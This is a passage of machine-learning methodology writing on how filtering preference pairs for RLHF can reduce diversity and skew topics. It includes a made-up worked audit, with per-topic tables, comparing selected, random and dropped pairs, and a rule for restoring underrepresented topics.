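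*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which RLHF made responses much less varied, even with a KL penalty. Accuracy and win rate don't measure variety because they score one response at a time. A developer can sample ten responses to each test prompt before and after training and count how many in each set differ substantially from one another.

Errors can build up in the same way. If the judge prefers an answer containing a false claim, more of the next round's samples contain that claim, and the judge prefers them again. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) addresses this kind of drift by keeping the mix of preferred features stable between rounds. This limited the growth in response length better than a length penalty did.

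Candidates from the same model may also be too similar to reflect what people disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that models' default behavior barely changed after training on choices among ordinary samples, but clearly changed after training on choices among deliberately varied ones.

Using several models can help over many rounds of training. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), small models trained repeatedly on their own text, and the best number of different models increased with the number of rounds. These experiments didn't use preference pairs, so they support occasionally adding outside responses but don't show how many to add.

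### A worked audit

In a made-up example, a developer has 20,000 pairs and uses a difficulty filter to select 10,000. The first step is to count how many pairs each topic lost.

| Topic | All pairs | Selected | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 8,000 | 4,900 | 61% |
| Writing | 4,000 | 2,400 | 60% |
| Coding | 3,000 | 1,500 | 50% |
| Math | 3,000 | 900 | 30% |
| Harmful requests | 1,200 | 240 | 20% |
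| Contested social questions | 800 | 60 | 8% |

A random selection would keep about half of each topic. For contested questions, that would be 400 pairs, give or take about 30, so the loss isn't due to chance. The developer should also list the prompts that never produced a pair, because they don't appear in this table.

Next, the developer trains three copies of the SFT model, one on the selected pairs, one on a random 10,000 pairs and one on the 10,000 dropped pairs. The developer trains each copy for the same number of steps, tunes its learning rate separately and repeats each run with several seeds. A judge that took no part in the selection then compares each model with the SFT model on 1,000 new prompts per topic. The last row weights the topics by their share of all the pairs.

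| Topic | Selected pairs | Random pairs | Dropped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 64 | 60 | 54 |
| Writing | 63 | 60 | 55 |
| Coding | 58 | 57 | 54 |
| Math | 49 | 55 | 56 |
| Harmful requests | 50 | 58 | 60 |
| Contested social questions | 47 | 52 | 45 |
| Weighted average | 59.1 | 58.4 | 54.5 |

The selection does slightly better on average but worse on three topics. Training on the dropped pairs also beats the SFT model on average, as Zhang and colleagues found with the pairs their influence rule dropped. That alone doesn't show that the filter was wrong. The topic-by-topic comparison with the random subset is more informative.

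The developer sets a rule before seeing the results. If the selection scores more than 4.5 points below the random subset on a topic, the topic needs attention. With 1,000 prompts, this is about twice the standard error of the difference. What happens next depends on the model trained on the dropped pairs:

1. If that model does at least as well as the random subset, the dropped pairs are useful. The developer restores the topic to its original share, using a random sample of its dropped pairs after a second judge has checked their labels. Here that means 600 more math pairs and 360 more pairs about harmful requests. To keep the total at 10,000, the developer removes 960 pairs about general questions and writing.
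2. If that model does worse than the random subset, the labels may be wrong or may reflect real disagreement. This applies to the contested questions. The developer asks several people from different groups to label the dropped pairs again and keeps their individual votes. Pairs with obvious mistakes stay out. The others return, and the developer reports the results for each group of raters separately, because a single judge's win rate would count one group's view as correct.

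The developer then trains on the revised selection and tests it on new prompts, since the first set helped decide which pairs to return.
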